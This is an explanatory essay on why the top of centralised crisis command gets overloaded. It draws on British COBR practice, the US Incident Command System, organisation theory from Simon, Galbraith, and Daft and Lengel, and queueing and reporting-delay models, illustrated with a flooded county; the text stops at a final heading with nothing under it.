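# Information overload at the top of centralised crisis command

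## What is the top of a crisis command system, and how can it be overloaded?

A crisis command system is the set of people, places and procedures through which a government or other large organisation directs its response to an emergency. Responders such as fire crews, police officers, hospital staff and engineers are at the bottom. The top, or apex, is the person or small group with final authority over the response, such as a prime minister and a few cabinet colleagues, together with the staff who brief them. Responders send reports and requests up to the top, which sends back decisions, money and equipment. The top stays roughly the same size whatever happens, but a bad flood can multiply the number of incidents responders face many times over within hours. Information overload occurs when the few people at the top receive more reports and requests than they can read, judge and answer.

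*The Crisis Approach*, Boin and 't Hart's survey of crisis research, describes a crisis as a situation in which a community perceives an urgent threat to its core values or life-sustaining functions and has to deal with it under uncertainty. Urgency shortens the time for reading reports, and uncertainty makes it hard to tell accurate reports from noise.

### Inside a crisis centre

The people at the top seldom see the emergency themselves. They work through a crisis centre, where staff collect reports, maintain a picture of events and pass decisions down. Many countries call this an emergency operations centre. It can be a physical room or virtual, according to the Emergency Management Institute's *Emergency Operations Center/Incident Command System Interface* (2025), a US training manual.

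Britain's national crisis centre is COBR, short for Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. *The Amber Book* (2025), the Cabinet Office's crisis handbook for central government, describes who works there. Ministers or senior officials attend the meetings, and a secretariat with three permanent cells supports them. The situation cell gathers reports and data and maintains the Commonly Recognised Information Picture, a running summary of facts, trends and coming decisions shown on screen at the start of key meetings. The policy cell prepares the decisions and records the resulting actions, while the operations cell manages the timetable, shift rosters and computers. Lawyers, intelligence analysts, press officers and commercial staff join as the crisis requires.

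American practice separates the centre from command more sharply. An Incident Commander runs the response at the scene. The centre finds people and equipment, shares information and plans for coming needs. Senior officials provide authority and set policy but do not choose the tactics. Many of the messages an American centre receives are therefore requests.

The main item in the incoming traffic is the situation report, a summary of events that a crisis centre issues at fixed times. Guidance for US local governments from IBTS, a non-profit body, lists the usual contents of a first report: casualty estimates, the areas and nature of the damage, effects on critical services, the help already deployed and the help still needed. The Arkansas Department of Public Safety's *G 775 Emergency Operations Center Management and Operations Student Manual* (2020) limits the term to "confirmed or verified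 information". This standard delays reports because someone has to confirm the information before it is sent.

Out of the centre go the shared picture itself, allocations of scarce equipment, lists of actions for departments, and messages to the public.

### From a flooded street to a minister

Suppose a river floods an English town at dusk. A fire officer finds thirty houses under water in one street and a care home that nobody can reach by road. The officer's report would follow the route set out by the Cabinet Office.

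The officer tells the fire service's control room and starts the rescue. Most emergencies go no higher, because local services handle them without central government.

If several services have to work together across a wider area, the report goes to a Strategic Co-ordinating Group, which brings together the emergency services, councils and health bodies. Its staff check the report, since three callers may have described the same street under two names. They settle what they can without passing it up. The summary they send on will probably include the street only in a total of homes flooded. It will name the care home only if the home needs something the area lacks, such as a military helicopter.

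A Government Liaison Officer, normally from the ministry responsible for local government, forwards the group's information and its unmet requests to London. With a single channel, local responders don't have to answer the same question for several departments. The report then goes to the lead department, which for a flood is the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs. Officials there combine the information from every affected area. Under the UK Government's flood plan, their situation reports should be "brief" as well as accurate.

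COBR's situation cell adds the department's report to the national picture. The policy cell sends back any issue that a lower level ought to solve, and the secretariat may refuse a poor paper or replace it with its own note. By the time a minister looks at the screen, the thirty houses are part of a national total, and the care home is either one line on a list of decisions or missing.

Each of these people is a filter, meaning a person, rule or program that decides which reports go up and in what form. Without filters, no minister could follow a crisis such as a flood. The Cabinet Office specifies one filter that requires the situation cell to challenge departments whose reporting does not match planning assumptions. This catches errors, but it also means that reports of events nobody planned for are the hardest to get through, and in an unusual disaster those may be the reports ministers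 most need.

The decision cycle runs from an event in the field to the action in the field that answers it. Part of its length comes from the timetable for reports and meetings. In the Cabinet Office's model day, departments send returns one hour after the secretariat's first meeting, the picture goes out an hour later, and senior officials meet at hour three. Departments send a second set of returns at hour five, for a ministers' meeting at hour seven. News of the care home that makes the second set reaches ministers in two hours. If it arrives just afterwards, and the next day keeps the same hours, it waits twenty hours for the next returns and twenty-six for the next ministers' meeting. In practice an official would telephone instead of waiting. Departments have a duty to raise new dangers as they emerge, and COBR can run round the clock at the start of a crisis. Most reports are ordinary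 and follow the timetable, which works well only if someone has already recognised the exceptional ones.

### Why authority moves upward

Officially, British decisions belong at the lowest appropriate level, a principle known as subsidiarity. They rise anyway, and often for good reasons.

Scarcity is one reason decisions move up to the top of a crisis command system. The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, in its *Fifth Report*, cited an official review's finding that the 2007 floods stretched resources "to the limit and beyond". When two local commanders want the same helicopter, each knows only their own town's need, so someone above them both has to choose. American senior officials sit in joint groups to rank such competing claims.

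The law also keeps some decisions at the top, so a fire officer cannot take them even when the need is clear at the scene. If a request for British troops is made in COBR, a defence minister must be there to accept it. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 need the government's collective agreement, and no government has yet made any.

Public attention can also move a matter to the top, even when the people below have the skill and equipment to handle it. Citizens, journalists and members of parliament expect the people in charge to take the critical decisions, and Boin and ‘t Hart point out that this expectation has political consequences even where it is unfair or illusory. Public, media and parliamentary interest is among the Cabinet Office's grounds for activating COBR.

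Besides these practical pressures, there is a belief that a crisis goes better when power is concentrated at the top. Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers (2024), in *The politics of crisis management in the Netherlands*, discuss this belief as the "centralisation reflex", an idea they trace to work by Paul 't Hart and colleagues in 1993. Their Dutch history includes several possible examples. In 2000 a fireworks factory exploded in Enschede and killed 23 people, and some months later a bar fire at a New Year's Eve party in Volendam killed 14. The Netherlands then moved its fire and emergency health services from municipalities into 25 safety regions, and a 2010 law put the mayor of each region's largest city in charge during a crisis. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and two political murders at home, the government created a national counterterrorism coordinator, whose organisation grew to include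 the national crisis centre.

Boin and colleagues offer this as an interpretation rather than proof of cause. That caution seems right, because the Enschede explosion had overwhelmed the local services, and pooling them was a sensible fix as well as a reflex. The belief is easy to find in official statements, though. The UK Government (2025), replying to the public inquiry into COVID-19, agreed that dangers to the whole system, such as pandemics and national power cuts, "clearly require a stronger and more directive role from the centre".

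Researchers disagree about whether crises really do become centralised and whether centralisation helps. Boin and 't Hart doubt that any single centre can manage a response comprehensively, however senior its members and however good its computers, because too many hurdles separate a leader's decision from its execution in the field. In *Foundations of Responsive Crisis Management*, Boersma and Wolbers (2021) identify another assumption behind the command-and-control tradition, that a centre can gather all the information about a crisis, combine it, and redistribute it in one unambiguous form. They call this the information warehouse. Concentrating decisions at the top makes sense if the centre can do this, but otherwise it moves decisions away from the people who have the information.

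### Swamped, slow and blind

Load is the rate at which matters needing attention arrive at the top, and capacity is the rate at which the top can deal with them. The backlog is everything that has arrived and is still waiting. Things can go wrong for the care home in three ways.

| Failure | What is wrong | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swamped | More arrives than the top can handle | The care home's request sits unread among two hundred others | Send fewer matters up, filter harder, add staff who can decide |
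| Slow | Decisions come too late | Ministers release the helicopter after the water has reached the bedrooms | Cut steps, meet more often, let people lower down act |
| Blind | The top lacks or disbelieves what others know | Ministers hear that the river wall is holding, because nobody has confirmed the breach | Find more sources, send someone to look, pass on unconfirmed reports marked as such |

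Blind, swamped and slow command centres look the same to people waiting for help, because in each case it doesn't arrive. But they need different remedies, and the remedy for one can make another worse. A blind centre needs more information, while a swamped one needs less. Officials who mistake a swamped centre for a blind one will demand hourly reports, which add to the overload and take responders away from their work. Officials who mistake a blind centre for a swamped one will tighten the filters when too little information is already getting through. A slow centre may need neither remedy, because it can have few messages waiting and an accurate picture but still face a five-hour wait for ministers to meet.

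The failures also cause one another. A backlog delays decisions, and an unread report leaves ministers as ignorant as one that nobody sent. After a crisis, a review can ask where the crucial report was at the time. Stricter filtering or more staff might have helped if it was waiting unread at the centre, but not if it had never arrived or if somebody had read it and not believed it. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, is the best-known case for that question.

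### Span of control

The Incident Command System, a standard way for American emergency services to organise a response, includes a standing rule against one kind of overload. The system grew out of the California wildfires of the 1970s, when agencies had trouble working together. It is now part of the National Incident Management System, which federal bodies must still use. The Department of the Interior reminds its bureaus of this requirement in *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01*.

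Span of control is the number of subordinates who report directly to one supervisor. *NIMS Management Characteristic*, a course page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), gives the optimum as five, and FEMA's *NIMS Management* gives the usual range as three to seven. FEMA treats the figure as a guideline that can change with the nature of the task and its hazards. The span is limited because a supervisor has to direct each subordinate, talk to each one and keep track of what they are using, and cannot do this properly for more than a certain number.

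The Emergency Management Institute's manual illustrates the rule with a search for a seven-year-old missing in coastal woods. At first, six people report to the Incident Commander: a medical technician, a search supervisor, an investigation supervisor, and officers for safety, the press and liaison. As more searchers arrive, the commander appoints an operations chief to direct the first three, which reduces the number to four. When hundreds of responders and volunteers turn up, chiefs for planning and logistics join, which brings the number back to six even though the search is now much larger.

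Limiting how many subordinates each supervisor has adds levels between the commander and the field. With five subordinates to each supervisor, 125 field teams need 25 supervisors, who need five above them, who report to one commander, which makes three levels of command. At three to one, the same teams need five levels. Each added level filters and delays information, so a limit that keeps the commander from being swamped can also help make the commander slow or poorly informed. The Incident Command System reduces this problem slightly by letting section chiefs exchange information with anyone in the organisation, though orders must still follow the chain of command.

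The rule also limits only the number of subordinates, not the number of matters they refer to their commander. A commander whose five subordinates settle nearly everything themselves has time to think. But if those subordinates face one event after another that no plan covers, and refer each one upward, they can swamp the commander even though the span of control is exactly what FEMA recommends.

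## Why does uncertainty send decisions upward until the top is swamped?

Researchers who studied companies between the 1950s and the 1980s explained why subordinates refer so many questions to their superiors. Their work is known as the information-processing view of organisations. People send a question up when no rule tells them what to do, which happens more often in unpredictable work than in routine work.

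### Attention as the scarce resource

Herbert Simon and James March argued that nobody can take in every relevant fact, compare every option and foresee every result. According to the summary of their 1958 book *Organizations* in *Artificial Organisations* (2026), organisations cope by dividing a problem into pieces that one person can manage and sending each person the right information.

Simon took this further in a 1971 talk. Information takes up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the work a report creates therefore falls on its readers. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reproduces Simon's example of a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry replaced them with much faster line printers, apparently without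 anyone asking whether the foreign minister and the officials could read any faster. A crisis centre makes the same mistake if it buys a faster reporting system but leaves its briefing staff unchanged.

Simon concluded from this that a new computer or office relieves everybody else only if it takes in more information than it gives out, or "listens and thinks more than it speaks". *Information and Attention*, an essay on the talk, quotes this rule for designers in full. By that standard, a situation cell that turns forty departmental returns into one page is worth having, but a liaison office that reads ten reports and writes twelve is a burden, even if all twelve are good.

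The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same panel as Simon, wanted some duplication and a less hierarchical network, because a single bottleneck can eliminate relevant information for good. Duplicate channels use up attention, which Simon wanted to save so that recipients weren't overloaded, but Deutsch was worried that relevant information would never reach them.

### From rules to exceptions

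Jay Galbraith, an American organisation theorist, used Simon's work to explain how overload builds up. In his paper *Organization Design* (1974), he set out to show why a task's uncertainty affects the form of the organisation that does it. He later defined uncertainty as the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organisation already has (quoted in Daft and Lengel, 1986, *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*). The larger the gap, the more people have to find out and decide while the work is going on, rather than settle in advance.

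Suppose a county with five districts runs its flood response under one commander, who works ten hours a day and needs ten minutes for each decision. The commander can make sixty decisions a day.

On an ordinary wet day, the districts face a hundred decisions. Ninety-five are covered by rules for situations the county expected, such as closing a road when the gauge reaches two metres or delivering sandbags to certain streets, so the districts can act without consulting anyone. No rule covers the other five, so the districts send these exceptions to the commander, who can see across the whole county and spends fifty minutes on them. This arrangement works as long as exceptions are rare.

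Then the river bursts its banks. The districts now face four hundred matters, but the rules cover only half of them because the rule-writers planned for a smaller flood, so the other two hundred go up as exceptions. Matters have quadrupled while exceptions have risen fortyfold, because a disaster both creates more matters and increases the share that the rules miss.

Galbraith's next step is to set goals. Instead of answering each question, the commander tells the districts to get everyone off the ground floor by nightfall, starting with care homes, and district officers decide how. Suppose this halves the referrals to a hundred. Some will remain because districts still compete for the same boats. If sixty are settled by evening, forty are still waiting.

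Galbraith argues that once the hierarchy cannot handle any more decisions, the organisation must either reduce the number of matters that need a decision from above or increase the number it can process.

### Four remedies and what they cost

Galbraith offered four ways to relieve this overload, which can be compared by sorting the county's hundred referrals by subject. Thirty are disputes over boats and crews, and twenty-five are requests for specialists whom the county holds centrally. Another twenty-five are about matters involving two neighbouring districts, such as a shared bridge. The last twenty, such as requests for troops, need the commander regardless.

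**Slack resources** are spare capacity, or targets loose enough to absorb surprises. A factory can hold extra stock or quote longer delivery dates. The county could keep spare boats, which would prevent most of the thirty disputes and leave about seventy referrals, but the boats would sit idle in most years. It could also move its deadline from nightfall to dawn, but families would then spend a cold night upstairs. Galbraith added that an organisation that chooses none of his remedies gets slack anyway because its work falls behind schedule, which in a flood means that rescuers arrive late even though nobody chose a later deadline.

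**Self-contained units** have everything they need for their own job. If each district has its own medics, engineer and emergency budget, the twenty-five requests for specialists mostly disappear. Simon supported this design with a parable about two watchmakers, who each build watches of a thousand parts. When the telephone rings, the one who works in small finished sub-assemblies loses little, while the other has to start the watch again. The drawback for the county is duplication. If each of the five districts has one general engineer, none has a specialist in river walls, and boats may lie unused in a dry district while the next one is short.

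**Vertical information systems** carry more data to the top and help people there use it. A shared map with sorted requests might cut the commander's time per decision from ten minutes to six, raising capacity to a hundred decisions a day, enough to clear the whole load. The county pays for computers, software and the staff to run them.

This remedy can also backfire. Galbraith warned that more information, delivered more often, may overload the decision maker. Suppose forty field teams and river gauges report every two hours, and the commander spends thirty seconds on each update. In a ten-hour day, that makes two hundred updates and a hundred minutes of reading. If they report every fifteen minutes instead, the commander gets sixteen hundred updates, which take over thirteen hours to read. More frequent reports help only if other people or programs read most of them, so Galbraith paired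 the investment in data with investment in assistants and computers for the decision maker.

**Lateral relations** let people at the same level settle a matter between themselves. Galbraith ranked them from direct conversation, through liaison officers, task forces and permanent teams, up to a matrix organisation, in which one person answers to two managers. District officers who share a bridge could agree by telephone when to close it. Agreements like this would remove most of the twenty-five cross-border matters. But they take up managers' time, and a half-hour meeting of five district officers keeps them from leading in the field for a combined two and a half hours. The commander may also hear of the agreement late or never, and so know less about the county than before.

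Used alone, spare boats, self-contained districts or lateral agreements would each still leave seventy or more referrals for a commander who can handle sixty. The county needs at least two of them, and any two would reduce the number to fifty or fewer.

People can communicate directly with their peers more easily in an emergency if they already did so before it. *Organizational Resilience to Supply Chain Risks During the COVID‐19 Pandemic*, an interview study, proposes that organisations run by authority face higher information costs than those run by consensus, which already have horizontal channels. The study did not measure these costs, but the proposition fits the county, where officers who have never spoken to each other will probably go through the commander.

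### What happens to doubt on the way up

Shielding the people at the top from detail makes them depend on other people's summaries. March and Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing conclusions from evidence and passing on the conclusions instead of the evidence (quoted in Hansen and Borch, 2021, *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*). For example, analysts turn a pile of completed questionnaires into a few tables. A reader can check whether the tables agree with one another, but mostly has to trust the analysts.

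An engineer sees a wet patch on a river wall at dusk. She reports some seepage, probably normal, but adds that the path was under water and she couldn't get close. The district writes "minor seepage, wall holding", which the county shortens to "walls holding". Each editor had good reason to cut words, and nobody lied. But the commander reads an unqualified statement and can't tell that it rests on one distant look in poor light.

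Averages can hide doubt in the same way. *An Interpretable Hierarchical Belief Rule Base for the Performance Evaluation*, an engineering paper on testing navigation sensors, illustrates this with a small calculation. Applied to river walls, the calculation would start with two inspectors grading the danger from 1 to 4, where 4 means that a breach is close.

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Average |
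|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North wall | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 2.8 |
| South wall | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.8 |

A crisis centre that receives only the averages will treat the walls alike, even though the north wall has a 30 per cent chance of being about to fail and someone should inspect it tonight. Sending all the percentages would preserve the uncertainty, but the centre would have to read four numbers per wall instead of one, and the combinations it might have to consider grow exponentially with the number of walls. A compromise that takes less reading is to send the average and the chance of the worst grade.

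People in the chain may also change the meaning of the messages they pass up. Huber (1986), in *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval*, calls this modification, as distinct from summarising, which shortens a message but keeps its meaning. Field and laboratory studies in Huber's review found that officials play up facts that flatter them and play down the rest. Senders also soften messages to spare the recipient distress, even when the recipient has no power to punish them. Huber concludes that people who think the recipient is under stress send reports that are easier to interpret but less faithful to events. Nearly everyone at the top is visibly under stress in an emergency, so a clear and reassuring report deserves some suspicion.

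### Missing facts and missing agreement

The right structure depends on the work. In *Information Processing as an Integrating Concept in Organizational Design*, Tushman and Nadler (1978) centre their theory on congruence, or fit, which means that an organisation performs best when its capacity to process information matches the amount its work requires. Too little capacity leaves decisions late or uninformed, while too much wastes money and time on unnecessary meetings and reports. A town council that held a COBR-style meeting for every burst pipe would have too much capacity for its work. Fit is difficult for crisis planners because the need can jump overnight, while an organisation takes months to change its structure.

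Tushman and Nadler, like Galbraith, treated uncertainty mainly as missing information. Daft and Lengel accept this but add a different problem, equivocality, where people hold conflicting interpretations of a situation. They compare uncertainty to the game of twenty questions, where each yes or no brings the player closer to the answer. In an equivocal situation, the players don't know what to ask or don't agree on which game they are playing.

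The number of residents in the care home is a matter of uncertainty, which one telephone call resolves. Whether the county is still carrying out a rescue or has begun to evacuate a city is equivocal, and more measurements won't settle it. Police, doctors and engineers may all have accurate figures and still disagree, because each group interprets them in the light of its own job. They have to talk until they agree on what is happening, or until someone with authority chooses one interpretation.

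A situation can involve one of the two problems, both or neither, which gives four cases. The advice for them is Daft and Lengel's, though the flood examples are new.

| | Few facts missing | Many facts missing |
|---|---|---|
| **People agree what is happening** | A routine rise in the river: follow standing procedures | A large flood of a familiar kind: ask many questions and collect figures |
| **People disagree what is happening** | A known weak dam that experts judge differently: exchange opinions and define the problem | A flood with unexplained illness and power cuts: collect figures and talk them through |

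In practice the columns and rows overlap, as Daft and Lengel concede, since a new fact may start a new argument. The distinction is still useful for choosing how to communicate. They cite their own earlier finding that managers preferred face-to-face conversation for equivocal messages and writing for clear ones. A situation report is written under fixed headings, so it suits missing facts but does little to resolve a disagreement about what the facts mean. If ministers respond to such a disagreement by ordering more frequent reports, they will add to the reading without settling it.

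This may be why people in a crisis complain of having both too little information and too much. *Implementation Science for Managers and Healthcare Organizations Responding to Emergencies* describes a survey of managers at a Swedish healthcare provider during the COVID-19 outbreak. The main themes in their answers included a shortage of information, especially early on, and an excess of it from emails and other sources. Despite the volume of email, some wanted better evidence about infection risks to staff and patients.

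### A theory made for factories

All of this theory came from studying companies, most of which had fairly stable work. In *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations*, Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues place *Organizations* in the industrial world of the 1950s, although they find that its concepts still resonate with researchers. A crisis differs from a 1950s factory in ways that affect only some parts of the theory.

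The core of the argument still holds in an emergency. People responding to one have no more attention than factory managers and less time to use it. They sooner face situations the rules don't cover, and the unanswered questions go to whoever has authority over the disputed resource.

The remedies apply less well to crises. Slack has to exist beforehand, and a large disaster uses it up first, as England's 2007 floods did. Self-contained units and lateral relations need people who know their partners and their powers, but a crisis brings together organisations whose staff may never have met. At the Swedish healthcare provider, some members of the emergency management group told interviewers that its emergency system, modelled on NATO's, had never been used there before.

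Galbraith's model also treats information as broadly true, though it takes effort to gather and process. In a flood some reports are wrong, so the centre has to check reports as well as read them. Even a true report can leave the reader less certain than before. Huber's review gives the example of a firm that learns of a new competitor after basing hundreds of plans on a sales forecast. News that a river wall has failed would likewise make commanders less certain of an evacuation plan.

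Another difference is that questions in a factory usually stay the same while they wait for an answer. A late decision about a machine part delays the product. In a crisis, if the commander takes six hours to release a boat, the people who asked for it may have escaped, died or moved to the roof. Their request is still in the queue and takes ten minutes to handle, even though it is out of date.

Some critics think this whole tradition trusts organisations too much. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) describes Simon as surprisingly confident about how organisations collect information and make decisions, and lists FEMA among the counterexamples. This is a strong objection to Simon's account of organisations at their best, but a weaker one to Galbraith's work, which was about how they break down.

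The experimental support was also thin when Huber reviewed it. Researchers had seldom measured how information load affects organisations. One influential study had linked complex and turbulent surroundings to a feeling of uncertainty, but an attempt to repeat it got quite different results. One experiment even suggests that the theory has part of the causation backwards. Huber and two colleagues ran a war game with American military cadets and varied how tightly they structured the groups. The tightly structured groups perceived more uncertainty about their surroundings than the loosely structured ones. Huber's review suggests that a tight structure may cut some members off from outside information, or that a loose one lets people trade it informally. A war game with cadets is very different from a real flood, but if the result holds there, a government that tightens control because it feels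 uncertain may end up feeling more so.

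## How much delay does a bottleneck at the top cause?

The commander of the flooded county could make sixty decisions a day, but people start to wait even on days with far fewer than sixty referrals, because referrals don't arrive at even intervals. Three may come in within a minute and then none for half an hour, and the commander can't save the idle time for the next rush. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how long the waits become.

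### One duty officer

Take a duty officer at a crisis centre who settles ten matters an hour, or one every six minutes on average. Matters arrive at random, some take longer than others, and the officer deals with them in order of arrival. As long as the load stays below capacity, the average time from a matter's arrival to its settlement is

average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − load)

Both rates are per hour, so the answer is in hours. At a load of five an hour, it is one fifth of an hour, or 12 minutes.

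| Load per hour | Share of time the officer is busy | Average time per matter | Average number of matters in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 minutes | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 120 minutes | 19 |

In every row the officer spends six minutes on a matter, and the rest of the time is waiting. An increase from nine matters an hour to nine and a half adds only one matter every two hours, but it lengthens the average delay by an hour. A supervisor would get a better warning from the length of the waiting list than from watching the officer, who is busy nearly all the time in both cases.

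When fifteen matters arrive an hour, the formula no longer applies because there is no steady state. The backlog grows by five an hour, so after four hours twenty matters are waiting and the next to arrive waits two hours. If arrivals then fall to five an hour, the backlog shrinks by five an hour and takes another four hours to clear. A four-hour surge therefore causes delays over a period of eight hours. If arrivals fall only to nine an hour, the backlog takes twenty hours to clear.

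Whole organisations have a similar breaking point. In *Optimal Information Transmission in Organizations*, Arenas, Cabrales and colleagues (2003) study a network in which problems appear at random and pass from person to person until they reach someone who can solve them. They derive the threshold beyond which congestion makes the network collapse.

Suppose the officer's subordinates settle 60 per cent of the fifteen matters themselves. Six an hour then reach the officer, and the average falls to 15 minutes. To match that by working faster, the officer would have to settle nineteen matters an hour, almost twice as many as before. This supports Galbraith's advice to reduce the number of exceptions. But if subordinates settle only 40 per cent, the average is an hour, and if they settle a third or less, the officer never catches up.

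### What the simple queue leaves out

A real officer doesn't take matters strictly in order. Suppose one of the nine matters arriving each hour is urgent, and the officer always takes it next after finishing the matter in hand. Urgent matters then take 12 minutes on average and the others 66. The average over all nine is still an hour, so the officer has shifted the delay to the less urgent matters without reducing it overall. That may be the right choice in a flood, provided somebody recognises the urgent matters when they come in.

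Many centres also have more than one person who can decide. If two officers share a single list of fifteen matters an hour, each matter takes just under 14 minutes on average, including the wait. If each keeps a separate list with half the matters, the average is 24 minutes, because one officer may be idle while the other has a queue. *Information Structures for Single Echelon Organizations* (Stabile, Levis and Hall, 1982) considers two ways to protect a group of decision makers from overload. The group can divide incoming messages by content, or its members can take messages in turn, which gives each person longer to think but introduces a delay. The 14- and 24-minute averages assume that the officers can decide separately. If both have requests for the same helicopter, they have to talk, which uses some of the capacity the second officer added.

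The formula also assumes that people work as well in the tenth hour as in the first. If nine matters arrive each hour and a tired officer slows from handling ten an hour to nine and a half, the average time doubles from one hour to two. Mistakes probably increase as well. In *A Dynamic Comparison of Organization Design Alternatives*, Ohta, Montes and Yamamoto turned Galbraith's four remedies into queueing equations and assumed that managers fail more often as their load rises. They did not measure this, but it is more plausible than a constant failure rate.

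Ohta and colleagues' account of how one exception is handled suggests that counting referrals understates the load. The executive office asks every other department for information before it decides, which takes two messages per department, and then informs everyone of the decision. In a county with five districts, one question from one district would generate eight messages to and from the other four before the commander made a decision. Ohta and colleagues also show that exceptions unbalance the workload in an organisation, since managers have more to do while the people below them may have time to spare.

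Most referrals wait at several desks on the way up. In *Economics of Information Processing in Operations Organizations*, Lederer treats each department in a hierarchy as a queue and adds up the delays from bottom to top, so a referral that spends half an hour at each of three desks is delayed by an hour and a half. Lederer also assumes that a department slows down as more subordinates report to it, because its staff lose time switching between tasks.

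In this model, extra capacity reduces delay most at the top. One more decision-maker there speeds up every matter that reaches the top, while spreading the same capacity over twenty-five districts gives each a twenty-fifth of a person. The cheapest hierarchy therefore leaves its top department less busy than those below. This assumes that staff cost about the same at every level, and Lederer accepts that steeply rising pay would reverse the result. Still, the result gives crisis centres a reason not to fill a commander's ordinary days with routine work, because the commander will need that time when a flood comes.

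### How old is the news in a report?

Regular reports cause a delay even when nobody is overloaded. Two numbers determine the length of this delay. The cut-off lag, L, is the time between the last moment news can go into a report and the moment the reader receives it. The interval, P, is the time between consecutive reports.

If each report covers events up to a cut-off L hours before delivery, and a new report arrives every P hours, the reader's newest information is L hours old when a report arrives and L + P hours old by the time the next one replaces it. With a cut-off two hours before delivery and a report every six hours, that information is between two and eight hours old, and five on average. An event just after the cut-off takes eight hours to reach the reader.

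Halving the interval to three hours cuts the average age to three and a half hours but doubles the number of reports to write and read. If the lag is halved to one hour instead, the average age falls to four hours, with less time to check the reports. Washington depended partly on timed reports during Hurricane Katrina, so the same calculation is relevant there.

Delays add up when each level writes its own report from the reports below it. Suppose districts, the county and the national centre each report every four hours, and each report arrives one hour after its cut-off. If each level's cut-off comes just after the reports from below arrive, the minister's newest information is between three and seven hours old. If each cut-off comes just before they arrive, it is between eleven and fifteen hours old. Changing the timetable can therefore remove eight hours of delay without anyone working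 faster.

Collecting more reports can also make the picture of a crisis less accurate. Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, ask how much data a firm should gather to estimate something that keeps changing. Each observation contains random error, so averaging more of them gives a better estimate of conditions at the time of observation. But averaging more observations takes longer, so conditions have changed more by the time the estimate is ready.

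The table applies the formula to a river level. Staff combine gauge readings in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and each round takes one time step. A single reading has an average squared error of 16. Each step of delay adds 1 to the squared error if the level is changing slowly and 4 if it is changing fast.

| Readings combined | Steps taken | Error left from the readings | Total error, slow river | Total error, fast river |
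|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| 32 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 20.5 |

The best number of readings is eight or sixteen for the slow river, but only two or four for the fast one. With sixteen readings of the fast river, the centre has a very good estimate of a past water level, but its estimate of the current level is slightly worse than if it had used a single gauge. Meagher and colleagues prove the general result for the case where staff cost nothing, so delay is the only reason to use less data. An official who asks for more information in a fast-moving crisis may therefore get a less accurate picture.

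Summaries written by subordinates have a similar drawback. In Van Zandt and Radner's *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (1996), a manager who reads a subordinate's report has less time for current data. They compare this to choosing between today's newspaper and somebody's summary of the past five days. If events move quickly enough, the newspaper is better, even if the subordinate is unpaid.

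### A thousand reports and any number of staff

A centre with a thousand reports to combine can share them out among several people. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), the economist Roy Radner works out how much this can help. He treats managers as information processors of limited capacity, and judges an organisation by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to turn information into a decision.

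In one step, a person can read one report and add it to a running total. The report may come from the field or be a colleague's subtotal. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, give the time that Radner's fastest arrangement needs. For N reports and S staff it is

steps = N ÷ S + log₂ S

where log₂ S is the number of times S can be halved before reaching one. The formula is exact when S is a power of two and divides N evenly.

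If eight people total the figures in a thousand reports, each reads 125. This takes 125 steps because they all work at once, and it produces eight subtotals. Four people then each read a neighbour's subtotal and add it to their own, which leaves four subtotals. Two people do the same, and then one person does, which leaves a single total. These three extra steps bring the number of steps to 128.

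The same method works for staff numbers that aren't powers of two, if an odd subtotal simply waits for the next round.

| Staff | Steps to read the reports | Steps to merge the subtotals | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 125 | 3 | 128 |
| 40 | 25 | 6 | 31 |
| 125 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| 500 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The first seven extra people save 872 steps. Going from 125 people to 500 saves four steps, and adding another 500 people saves none. Meagher and colleagues' version of the model confirms this limit, because ten steps are enough for at most 512 reports and eleven for at most 1,024. A thousand reports therefore need at least eleven steps, however many people help. If a step takes six minutes, one person would need 100 hours, eight people would need just under 13 hours, and a staff of any size would need at least an hour and six minutes.

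In the fastest arrangement, everyone starts by reading field reports, including the person at the top, who then takes subtotals directly from people of several different ranks. The telephone company AT&T called this skip-level reporting. In a regular pyramid, managers have nothing to do until the level below finishes. Cukrowski (1995), in *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm*, gives an example with eight items. A pyramid of seven people takes six steps, but four people with skip-level reporting need only four steps if everyone works at the same speed.

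Radner himself observed that few real organisations work like this, and Cukrowski offers an explanation. The model covers tasks such as adding numbers or finding the largest, where the grouping of the items doesn't affect the answer. A centre can add up flooded homes this way, but it can't decide whether to evacuate a city by merging subtotals, because the people involved may want different things. In Cukrowski's analysis, a more regular structure takes longer but reduces the error when people have different ideas of the best choice. Schulte and Grüner found, however, that when everybody wants the same thing but makes random mistakes in choosing between two options, Radner's fast arrangement also gives better decisions than either of the regular hierarchies they tested. A faster structure therefore reduces accuracy mainly when people disagree about the aim.

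Another way to reduce the delay is to stop sending everything to one place. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, compares a central office that divides a resource among all its branches with one that gives each division a share to divide further. With sixty-four branches, the single office uses data ten steps old. With eight divisions of eight branches, each division uses data seven steps old, but the centre uses data fourteen steps old. In a flood, districts would move boats between streets using newer information, but the county would move boats between districts using older information. That trade-off is good if most urgent moves are within a district.

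### Passing up only the hard problems

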